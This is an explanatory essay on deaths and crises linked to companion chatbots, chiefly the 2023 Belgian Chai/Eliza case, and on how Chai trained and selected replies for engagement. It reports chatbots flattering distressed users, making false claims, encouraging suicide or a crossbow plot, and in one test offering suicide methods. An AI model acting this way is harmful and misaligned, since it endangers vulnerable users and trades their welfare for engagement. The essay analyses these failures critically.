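# Suicides and crises linked to small companion chatbots: product design or a general failure of language models?

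## The Belgian case of 2023 and the question it raises

A companion app offers chatbots as friends, partners or characters rather than as assistants for tasks. Chai and Replika are two of the better-known ones. Every such chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts how a given text will continue. Since 2023, news reports and lawsuits have linked several suicides and mental-health crises to conversations on these apps. In one early case, a Belgian man killed himself in 2023 after talking to a Chai chatbot for six weeks.

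The model behind that chatbot was small, free to download, and far less capable than the best models from leading laboratories at the time. Some people conclude that the app's makers caused the harm through their product design, and that the case therefore has little bearing on how the leading laboratories train their models. Others think the problem lies in language models generally, and that the leading laboratories' best models could fail a user in the same way.

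### What La Libre reported

Most of what the public knows comes from *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the man's widow in the Belgian newspaper La Libre. The reporter had also read the conversations. The paper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children. Both were in their thirties. Pierre worked as a health researcher and had begun a doctorate, but set it aside after disappointing results. Over about two years he read more and more about climate change, withdrew from his family and grew very anxious. He no longer saw any human solution to climate change and put his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He had become very religious.

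He was unwell before he found the chatbot. About a year earlier, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe anything. A follow-up in the Flemish newspaper De Standaard, *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), adds that he had a history of psychological difficulties.

The chatbot was called Eliza. Pierre told his wife about it, and at first she paid little attention, though he was soon typing to it morning and evening. She learned what the conversations said only after his death, when the family found them on his computer and phone. They had started as a fairly rational discussion of overpopulation and the limits of growth. La Libre found that Eliza went along with his reasoning "almost systematically", never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries. Eliza later told him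 that his wife and children were dead, that he loved Eliza more than his wife, and that Eliza would stay with him forever. At some point he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence, and the replies seemed to De Standaard to encourage him. In the last exchange that La Libre printed, Eliza brought up his wish to die and asked about earlier attempts, but did not direct him to help.

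Claire is convinced that he would still be alive without those six weeks, and the psychiatrist he occasionally saw told La Libre much the same. But Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the broadcaster VRT, wrote in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023) that the direct link remained difficult to prove.

### The wrong model in the headlines

Several early reports named the wrong technology. La Libre wrote in its introduction that Eliza ran on ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times ran one version of the story under the headline *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (The Brussels Times, 2023). On 29 March The Brussels Times corrected its statement that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had developed the technology. Eliza's model was derived from GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021 as an open alternative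 to OpenAI's GPT-3. The confusion persists in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, where the AI-written entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* names GPT-J in its summary but refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in the explanation underneath.

Confusing the two models matters here because OpenAI had given ChatGPT a good deal of training that GPT-J never had, and the argument about product design and model training depends on what that extra training does.

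### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens, according to EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-J 6B*. The text came from the Pile, a large English collection that the card describes as containing profanity and other abrasive language.

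Nothing in that formula refers to the person reading the output. A base model that receives a dialogue between a despairing man and an adoring companion will tend to produce more of the same, because that is how such a text would probably continue. EleutherAI states in its model card that GPT-J is not meant for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, that it "cannot be used for human-facing interactions" as it stands, and that it will not respond the way ChatGPT does.

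Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of texts. The training method can stay the same while the texts change. For example, a base model fine-tuned on novels will produce text that reads more like a novel. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, and it turns a base model into an assistant.

Preference optimisation usually comes next. It trains or selects replies using a signal of what people like. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used on GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People compared several of the model's answers to the same prompt and marked which were better. In RLHF, these judgements are used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers by how well people would probably like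 them. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed from it only through this fine-tuning on human data, yet they followed instructions more reliably. One reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for the work is relevant to the Belgian case. They called the base model's objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

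RLHF is only one way of doing this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it in a wider class of methods, some of which skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data. He uses "post-training" for everything that comes after the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose models increasingly come from post-training, although more computing power for the initial training still helps.

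All of these methods need a target, which the developer picks. Raters can prefer honest and safe answers, but they can also prefer flattery, which teaches the model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. The target can also be whether users keep talking, which is roughly what Chai chose.

The most visible part of the product built around the trained model is the persona, the character that a chatbot is told or trained to play. On Chai, one model could play many characters. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) lists "possessive girlfriend" and "your goth friend" among them, and users could build their own by writing an opening message, a prompt and some facts for the bot to remember. Eliza was the name of the default bot, but a search for it also brought up several user-made versions with different personalities.

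Memory is also part of the product, more than users may realise. GPT-J can process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, so six weeks of conversation would have been far too long for it. Eliza nevertheless told Pierre that it remembered an earlier discussion. Lovens (2023) reported this in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, an interview with Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School and had read the exchanges. She called the claim a lie. A model that continues a conversation between two people who know each other would be expected to make false claims of about this kind.

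There are also filters, which block certain messages, and crisis messages, which appear when a user mentions suicide. After the death, De Standaard's reporters posed as a depressed person on Chai, and a chatbot they had made soon encouraged suicide. No warning appeared. The app did have a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off. The reporters sent the company a screenshot, and within days it had added a message directing users to a helpline. When Vice tested the app after this change, the chatbot still gave dangerous answers to explicit requests. The helpline text appeared below the chatbot's reply, and the model that wrote the reply was unchanged.

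### What "small" can mean

The Chai chatbot may be called small because of its number of parameters. GPT-J has about 6 billion and the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. According to EleutherAI's table, training the larger model also took about twenty times as much computation. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending for a short passage, GPT-J got 66.1% right and the largest GPT-3 got 78.9%. A version of GPT-3 close to GPT-J in size got 67.4%. EleutherAI warns that such figures may not be strictly comparable, but GPT-J seems to have been an ordinary model for its size, which was modest even in 2021.

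"Small" can also describe the company. Chai Research had "only a handful of employees", according to De Standaard, and its co-founder Thomas Rialan spoke of "a very small team". But in the company's own paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) claim millions of daily users.

People also often use "small" to mean that little safety work went into the chatbot. EleutherAI had published a raw model with a warning, and Chai added a crisis message only after a man had died.

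These properties need not go together. A company of five can rent a frontier model, safety training included, and a large laboratory can release a model with few parameters that it has trained with great care. All of the properties were present in the Belgian case, so we cannot tell from that case alone which one mattered. Someone who argues that "it was only a small model" may have shown either that the model was incompetent or that nobody was overseeing it, and these problems have quite different remedies.

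### Two accounts

According to the design account, the harm came from choices about the product, such as its purpose, personas and safeguards, and the same model would have done much less damage with different choices. Chai offered an affectionate character to anyone who wanted one, let a distressed man talk to it for six weeks and had no safeguard for when he mentioned suicide.

De Ketelaere gave an early version of this view in the interview with Lovens. She blamed the personality settings, which let a bot's maker specify "jealous" or "controlling", and a launch without the kind of testing a new medicine must pass. She said the chat should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide appeared. These points hold up well. Her suspicion that somebody was amusing himself with Pierre through the chatbot rests on Eliza's exclamation marks and casual phrases, which a model trained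 on human writing produces without anyone's help.

The alignment account holds that the harm shows a failure in how language models acquire their dispositions, whatever the product. Training a model to predict text and then to please people does not reliably make it act for the good of the person it is talking to. General assistants have this problem too, though it is easier to see in companion apps.

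Both views appeared within days of the news. On the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), a translation of De Standaard's article, one reader blamed EleutherAI and Chai for releasing models without the safety mechanisms that ChatGPT had. Another thought the outcome predictable for a company that optimises chatbots for engagement. A third asked whether the model was misaligned or just too unreliable. Unreliability fits neither view neatly, since a chatbot that tells a man his living children are dead may simply have failed to keep track of the conversation. The AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* files the case under human-computer interaction, as "overreliance and unsafe use", and not under failures of AI systems, but this is weak evidence because a machine did the classifying.

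GPT-J was a weak model with none of a frontier laboratory's training, and the failure still happened, so frontier training cannot be the only cause of failures like this one. This does not show that frontier training is harmless or that it prevents such failures, because two systems can fail in the same way for different reasons.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide in October 2025 after exchanging more than 4,700 messages with Gemini, Google's general assistant. Mint's *US man dies by suicide after chatbot ‘wife’ suggested digital reunion* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report and his father's lawsuit, reports that the chatbot called him husband, went along with an elaborate fiction and presented death as a way of being together. Much of this resembles what La Libre described in the Belgian case. But Gemini also tried to intervene at least 12 times and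 recommended crisis support more than once, while the replies from Eliza that La Libre printed include nothing similar. Perhaps both models were continuing whatever story the user had begun. It is just as possible that Eliza's model had never learned a safe response, whereas Gemini had learned one but stopped giving it because of the long conversation and a tendency to please users that came from its training.

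Transcripts will not show which explanation is right. Finding out requires keeping the product the same while changing the training, or vice versa. The Belgian case is also a less clean example of a base model's behavior than it first appears, because Chai had already trained GPT-J further toward its own objective by the time Pierre opened the app.

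## How Chai's chatbot was trained and how it chose its replies

Chai described its method in the same March 2023 paper in which it claimed millions of daily users. Irvine and colleagues wanted chatbots that hold people's attention and bring them back to the app. They followed the outline of InstructGPT, which was to fine-tune a base model, train a reward model on human feedback, and then use the reward model to get better replies. But they put quite different things into these steps and got a quite different chatbot.

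### Novels in place of instructions

Chai started from a GPT-J model fine-tuned on novels and other literature, whereas OpenAI had begun with instruction tuning. Irvine and colleagues found that training on literature, including screenplays, led to more captivating replies than training on ordinary dialogue, which led to "bland and uninteresting responses". They give no figures for this comparison.

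A model fine-tuned on fiction tends to continue a conversation as if it were a story. Novels often feature jealous lovers and people who promise to die for each other, and these scenes don't normally include a helpline number, so this step did not prepare the model to respond to a real person in danger.

### A reward model trained on what users did

OpenAI had people compare answers by hand. Irvine and colleagues considered that slow and expensive, so they took their signal from users' behaviour. They assembled 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded how many more messages the user sent after it. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on writing for long enough. For a conversation with T replies, reply number i gets the label

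yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > T − K,

where K is the number of further messages the user has to send. With K = 2 and ten replies, the first eight count as engaging and the last two do not. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups. The version here follows the explanation in words.)

The rule doesn't account for why people stop or continue. If someone puts the phone down because he feels better, the last replies still count as failures, while a message that frightens someone into typing more counts as a success.

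The reward model was a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Chai trained it on these labels to estimate

R(r) = P(y = 1 | the reply r and the conversation before it).

In the later tests, the reward model used only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, perhaps 190 words. Irvine and colleagues also tried 512 tokens, but this did not make conversations longer. A reward model of this kind could pick the reply the user was most likely to answer, but it could not take into account where the conversation had been heading for weeks.

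At the last step the chatbot wrote N candidate replies to the user's message, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score:

shown reply = argmax R(r) over the N candidates.

This is called best-of-N selection, and Chai settled on four candidates (N = 4). Raising the number to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but took four times as much computation. Each added second of waiting also shortened conversations by about 3%. The reward model never changed the chatbot's parameters. Irvine and colleagues present the method as a first step toward proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning technique that would change them.

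### What the live tests measured

Chai ran its tests on real users, giving one group the chatbot with a reward model and another the same chatbot without it. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether the conversation would continue, using 12 million rows that each held one reply and the conversation leading up to it. This model made conversations about 51% longer. A thirty-day test then compared three targets for the reward model, each on its own group of new users.

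| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points and are all relative to the chatbot without a reward model. The paper does not give the underlying rates. If the chatbot without a reward model had kept 10 of every 100 new users active after 30 days, the best version would have kept 13.

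The training target that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. The app also has a button that requests another reply, and pressing it is a mild complaint about the current one. A reward model that favors replies that avoid this complaint is fairly close to the one OpenAI trained by asking people which answer they preferred. So I am wary of describing Chai's system as designed only to prolong conversations.

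 Its best result came from combining that aim with a fairly ordinary measure of satisfaction.

The reward model also lengthened conversations with a different chatbot, Pygmalion, which was another fine-tuned GPT-J. When neither chatbot used a reward model, conversations with Pygmalion were 16% longer than those with Chai's version. Adding the reward model to Pygmalion raised that figure to 54%. The reward model could therefore choose replies written by more than one model, and Chai could have replaced either part of the system while keeping the other.

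All of these results measure engagement. Irvine and colleagues did not count harmful replies or ask whether users felt better or worse. According to their appendix, the app recorded 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but about 500 (0.1%) had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can make an average unstable, the researchers excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages from their length figures. This was reasonable, but it left out the people who were most absorbed in the app. A man who wrote morning and evening for six weeks would probably have been missing from the length figures, but he would have counted as a success in the retention figures on day 30.

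The paper is also unfinished in places, with one result given only as "X%". The main figures have error margins and come from large groups, but they are a company's account of its own product.

### How selection can make rare replies common

Best-of-N selection can change what users see a great deal while the model stays the same. Suppose that a share p of the candidates are of some particular kind, such as declarations of love, and that the reward model always ranks that kind first. The user then sees one whenever at least one of the N candidates is of that kind, which happens with probability

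1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each candidate has a 5% chance of being such a reply, users see one in 5% of turns with one candidate, 18.5% with four and 56% with sixteen. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has published how often Chai's model proposed such replies or how the reward model ranked them.

The calculation assumes that the 5% applies at every turn. If such candidates came in clusters, with some turns producing almost nothing else and most producing none, selection would make less difference. The formula also leaves out an effect in the opposite direction. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation that the model continues, so one declaration of love makes another more likely.

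Selection can also suppress a kind of reply. If the reward model always ranked the same kind of reply last, users would see one only when all four candidates were of that kind, about six times in a million turns. A reward model with a different target could therefore have made Chai's chatbot much safer without any change to GPT-J. But a reward model can only choose from the replies GPT-J generates. If one candidate in a thousand pointed a suicidal user toward help, and the reward model always ranked it first, users would still see such a reply in only 0.4% of turns with four candidates. To improve on that, Chai would have needed to retrain the model or bypass it.

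### Human feedback without instruction tuning

The system in the paper used GPT-J, which was trained on general text and then on novels. It then used data on user behaviour to choose which replies people saw. Unlike a raw base model, the chatbot had gone through preference optimisation, but without the earlier instruction tuning that teaches a model like ChatGPT to be an assistant.

The system Chai described used human feedback, so feedback cannot be ruled out as a cause in the Belgian case just because the underlying model was small and open. It is also hard to use the case as evidence against the training that frontier laboratories do, because Chai's system lacked a stage of that training and had a different target. The design account and the alignment account disagree partly about whether choosing that target counts as design or as training.

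Chai's founders told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper does not describe this in the strict sense, in which feedback changes the chatbot's own parameters. In its website's timeline, Chai Research dates its first PPO model to May 2023, after the man's death, and says the model was meant to make chat sessions less likely to end.

The same timeline makes it uncertain whether selecting replies for engagement affected his conversations. Irvine and colleagues do not say which version he used. Chai dates its first in-house model to February 2023 and the release of best-of-four selection to March. Newspapers were reporting his death by 29 March, so his six weeks on the app must have begun by mid-February. Chai tested reward models on groups of users before the general release, and he may have been in one of those groups. If he was not, some or all of his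 conversations took place without a reward model.

The model that wrote the replies is better documented. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, state that all of the app's chatbots used GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and literature, and that the company had revised this model several times since May 2022. La Libre observed that Eliza almost never contradicted the man, but this does not establish whether replies were selected for engagement, because a model trained on fiction might go along with him even without such selection.

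### What Chai said and did after the death

Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to hold EleutherAI's open model responsible, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's doing. The statement is credible partly because it was against the company's interest, but it may overstate Chai's role. For the model fine-tuned on novels, both of Chai's papers link to lit-6B, which appears on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under an account other than Chai's. EleutherAI did not do that fine-tuning, but an outsider may have, with Chai choosing the resulting model.

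The reward models in the paper predict continued conversation, requests for another reply or star ratings, and none of these targets matches Rialan's word "emotional". Emotional replies may have scored well because people answered them, but Irvine and colleagues did not test this.

The other co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the team had worked around the clock on the crisis message, which he compared to the notices on Twitter and Instagram. He sent a picture in which a character called Emiko answered a question about suicide with a hotline and a casual remark that it was "pretty bad". Vice's own test had shown that the new message did not stop the model from writing dangerous answers.

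In the following months Chai published two papers on safety. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that some moderation can increase retention, while heavy-handed moderation spoils the experience. If so, safety and engagement conflict less than critics assume. But the paper again measures success by retention, and by that standard a safeguard that protects a few people in crisis while slightly annoying everyone else would look like a failure.

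According to the safety framework, Chai tested each new character before it went live by feeding it thousands of logged conversations and running a classifier over its responses. The company discarded the character if too many responses looked unsafe. It measured safety across the whole app only by the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. That share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and the company concluded that its model was safe to deploy.

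Counting words is a poor way to measure the danger in the Belgian case. A chatbot can tell a man that his family is dead and that it will stay with him forever without using an obscene or violent word. A reply that mentions suicide to offer help could well count against the app. All three updates also came before or around the time of the man's death, so the measure was already improving while the app had no crisis message.

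### Larger models and the same target

Chai's models later became larger. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the company describes a system that picked one of three models at random for each reply: Pygmalion, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and Chai's own 6-billion-parameter model. Each had its own reward-based selection. Every model continued the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so the mixture read like one character with a wider range. Over 30 days, it retained users better than GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model that Chai served to a separate group in the same app. Each of the three models alone was less engaging than GPT-3.5, so being small was no advantage in keeping people on the app.

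According to Chai Research, it moved to models with 24 billion parameters in October 2024 and added two with 235 billion each, nearly forty times the size of GPT-J, in December 2025. It also began to train the models themselves on users' preferences. It credits direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model, with a 20% rise in engagement in 2024, and a related method with another 15% in 2025. The company says its work on the largest models aimed to increase revenue and screen time, and it reports that both rose by 25%. Because Chai has replaced its small model, that model's weakness cannot explain harm on the app today.

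Beauchamp explained the selection step in an early 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. By then the app generated 16 candidates for each reply, and he gave "do you think the user is going to respond to it" as a simple example of what a reward model can predict. A typical session lasted 90 minutes. He also said that his early bots for news and recipes attracted nobody, and that the first to catch on was a therapist bot his sister had made. Chai therefore had reason to expect users in distress from the beginning. He said the models passed safety tests within about a month, after which the company no longer needed the tests.

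Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai to answer questions about July to September 2025. Its report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm in a message. The report also includes Chai's claim that such messages went to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", but does not explain the contradiction. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Chai's 2023 helpline message, which the company may have since dropped or restricted.

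Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. It used classifiers to remove harmful material from users' past conversations, then fine-tuned its models on what remained. It also told the regulator, eSafety, that it used a reward model to hold back harmful replies on every model it hosted itself. This is the safer use of reply selection described above. eSafety did not assess how well any of these tools worked.

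Chai Research has since announced further safety measures in a press release, *CHAI 3X Annual Growth Reaching $70M ARR & Latest AI Safety Update* (2026). The company says that a classifier scans conversations for suicidal thoughts and that its chatbots should point people to helplines, professionals, friends or family. It also claims to follow the guidelines of the International Association for Suicide Prevention. However, it refers readers who want its methodology to the 2023 safety framework, which uses a word count.

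According to its *Safety Center*, Chai Research now restricts the app to adults and checks users' ages by selfie or identity document. The company promises that the system scans every message for self-harm and then either refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply. It also promises that users who express an intent to harm themselves get a notice with crisis services. If this works as described, it is a much stronger safeguard than the helpline text of 2023, which appeared underneath the dangerous reply but left it on the screen.

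## Other companion-app cases and what case reports can show

Chai published enough about its system that outsiders know roughly which model generated the replies in the Belgian case. In the other well-known companion-app cases, the public knows much more about the user than about the model. The evidence also varies in quality. A British judge heard six days of psychiatric testimony about one Replika user, while several American cases rest on passages that a family's lawyers chose for a lawsuit.

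### Two teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI was the most popular companion app in early 2025, with about 51 million downloads, according to *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. A court order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), summarizes her allegations in detail. The judge had to treat the allegations as true at that stage and did not decide whether they were.

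Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were sexual. He once promised to stay alive so they could be together, and the character asked him to stay faithful to it. Over the following months he withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found the phone five days later and wrote to the character that he would come home to it. The character asked him to come as soon as possible, and he died soon afterwards.

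Character.AI argued in court that this last conversation did not mention suicide. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Guo that people can mean suicide without using the word. A safeguard triggered by the word, which De Ketelaere wanted for Chai, would have missed these messages. But Garcia alleges that Sewell had earlier told the character about suicidal thoughts repeatedly, and that it asked whether he had a plan, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. A system that still took those earlier messages into account would have had good reason to treat the last ones as dangerous.

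Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in 2023. *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (Washington Post, 2025) describes her as an honor-roll student who loved art. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was feeling isolated when she started confiding in a Character.AI chatbot called Hero. Her parents told CBS News that they had watched her online life carefully but had never heard of the app. Police found it open on her phone at a romantic conversation. Journalists from CBS's 60 Minutes read more than 300 pages of her conversations, so people outside the family and its legal team have seen a good part of them.

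Her parents allege that she told the chatbot several times that she planned to kill herself and that it never offered help. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) adds that she repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in her journal, as Sewell had in his, apparently believing that death would take her into the character's world. Teenagers on social media were already using "shifting" for attempts to move one's mind into a fictional world, so she and Sewell may both have picked up the idea there rather than from the app.

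Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit in January 2026, and the court dismissed it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The same defendants settled four more suits in New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms, as the Croatian news site tportal reports in *Nagodba u prvim velikim tužbama protiv AI chatbotova zbog mentalnog zdravlja djece*. The Peralta case is probably one of the four, because Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) filed it in Colorado and a lawyer from that firm represented the plaintiffs in all five settled cases. Because of the settlements, no jury has tested the evidence, and no trial has shown how Character.AI trained its models.

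Kentucky is still suing Character.AI. The suit, filed in January 2026, was the first by a US state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In October the state's attorney general filed an unredacted version, which Reuters describes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, published in The Straits Times. The state alleges that one chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and that another encouraged self-injury. It also alleges that a user complained to the company in March 2025 that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves.

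The insults are hard to explain as sycophancy. A model playing a bully might write them because a bully in a story would. Reuters notes that it is unclear how the chats came about, which matters because someone who tries to provoke a hostile character may get hostile replies quickly.

It is hard to call Character.AI's model weak. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA, Google's dialogue model. Garcia alleged that Google invented and first built the model underlying Character.AI, but a Google spokesman says the company played no role in developing Character.AI's products. In August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model. The court order does not state the model's size or what any preference optimisation targeted.

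Garcia also alleges that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data, and less on the user's description. De Ketelaere's criticism of Chai would suggest stricter rules for user-made personalities, but if Garcia is right, such rules would have achieved less on Character.AI.

### A plot on Replika and a test of Nomi

Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that December talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023), a BBC live report, described Sarai as a chatbot "girlfriend" who encouraged his plans. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives a more complicated account.

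Chail told a psychiatrist that he had come up with the plan in early 2021. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. On 11 December he said he would probably die, and Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner, and it said this would be all right. On 24 December it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. The next morning he gave himself up. He told police he had remembered Sarai's words about his purpose, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

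Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by the time of the offence, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, did not think he had been psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. Chail himself said that the prospect of being with Sarai after death had been quite a big motive, though the chatbot also seems to have given him a reason to stop.

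Sarai's replies were also inconsistent on smaller matters. When he suggested on 18 December that it loved him only because of its programming, it called itself a robot. The next day it told him that the love was real. As with Eliza's false claims, the model may only have been continuing each exchange plausibly. Hilliard does not describe the model, but the conversations took place almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when assistants trained with RLHF were not yet in wide use.

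Nobody was in danger in the Nomi case. Al Nowatzki, a Minnesota podcaster who likes to test the limits of chatbots, had been talking for five months to Erin, an AI girlfriend on Glimpse AI's app Nomi. He steered the story to the point where Erin was dead and speaking from the afterlife. Guo reports that when he said he wanted to join Erin there, the chatbot told him to kill himself and gave instructions. Nowatzki wondered whether his strange plot or the personality he had chosen was to blame, so he started again with a new chatbot on default settings. He says that it recommended methods within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets the chatbot write first, and the next day he found two messages urging him on.

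Nowatzki got similar replies after dropping both the plot and the chosen personality, which makes it less likely that either fully explains them. But he wrote all the prompts himself and ran the second test only once, so the result gives little idea of how often ordinary users would see such replies. Since 2023, other users had described on the company's Discord server how chatbots brought up suicide. Raffaele Ciriello, who studies AI companions, writes in *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* that he also tested the app after an anonymous tip and got detailed instructions for suicide and violence.

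Glimpse AI told Nowatzki that it did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts". This was a product decision, regardless of which model the app used. Guo does not identify the model, and the company told her only that it keeps teaching the AI to listen and to care about the user.

### Cases on ChatGPT and Gemini

Many of the new cases reported in 2026 involve general assistants. No comparable death linked to an app of Chai's size seems to have reached the news that year, though families have less reason to sue a company with few employees and little money.

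Jonathan Gavalas, whose conversations with Gemini resembled the Belgian man's, is one example. His father also alleges that Gemini got him to prepare an armed attack close to Miami's international airport, supposedly so that the AI could enter the physical world, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Believed It Kept Woman's Soul Before Tragic Death, Lawsuit Claims*. Chail, by contrast, already had a plan before he started using a chatbot.

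Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant in Alabama, started using ChatGPT in December 2024 and died by suicide the following June. Her family alleges that the model, GPT-4o, became her confidante, lover and finally her God, and told her that she would return after death in a purified form. OpenAI disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*.

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, first used ChatGPT in 2023 for technical problems and began discussing suicide with it the next year. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT at first directed Carrier to emergency services but, after updates meant to make it sound more human, validated her suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from using crisis lines. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an older version that is no longer available (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging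 ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*).

OpenAI and Google had given the models in these cases instruction tuning and preference optimisation, so "weak model" does not describe them. Madison and Carrier also began with a general assistant and ordinary tasks, unlike the usual companion-app case. If the allegations are true, the assistant became a companion during the conversations.

| Case | Model and training | Product features | Who saw the conversations | What is alleged | What is established |
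|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, Character.AI | The company's own model, size and training target not given in the court order | Romantic characters, a "therapist" character, rated for ages 12 and up at the time | Garcia's lawyers, who put excerpts in the complaint | The app made him dependent and caused his death | No findings, because the parties settled |
| Peralta, Character.AI | As above | A confidant based on a video-game character, romantic chats | Her parents and 60 Minutes | She repeatedly announced a plan and got no help | Police found the app open at a romantic chat |
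| Chail, Replika | Not described by the judge | A companion he created, romantic role play | The court and psychiatrists | The chatbot encouraged the plot | The plan came first, and the replies both reassured him and helped stop him |
| Nowatzki, Nomi | Not identified by Guo | A romantic persona, then default settings with unprompted messages | Nowatzki, and Guo through screenshots | The second chatbot gave methods within six prompts | The first chatbot urged suicide and gave instructions |
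| Gavalas, Gemini | Frontier model with instruction tuning and preference optimisation | General assistant | At least his father's lawyers | The chatbot directed an attack plan and then pressed him to die | No findings |
| Madison, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, with instruction tuning and preference optimisation | General assistant | At least the family's lawyers | It reinforced her delusions and encouraged her death | No findings, and OpenAI disputes the claims |
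| Carrier, ChatGPT | An older version, since withdrawn | General assistant, allegedly updated to sound more human | At least the family's lawyers | It stopped directing her to help and discouraged crisis lines | OpenAI confirms that an older version was involved |

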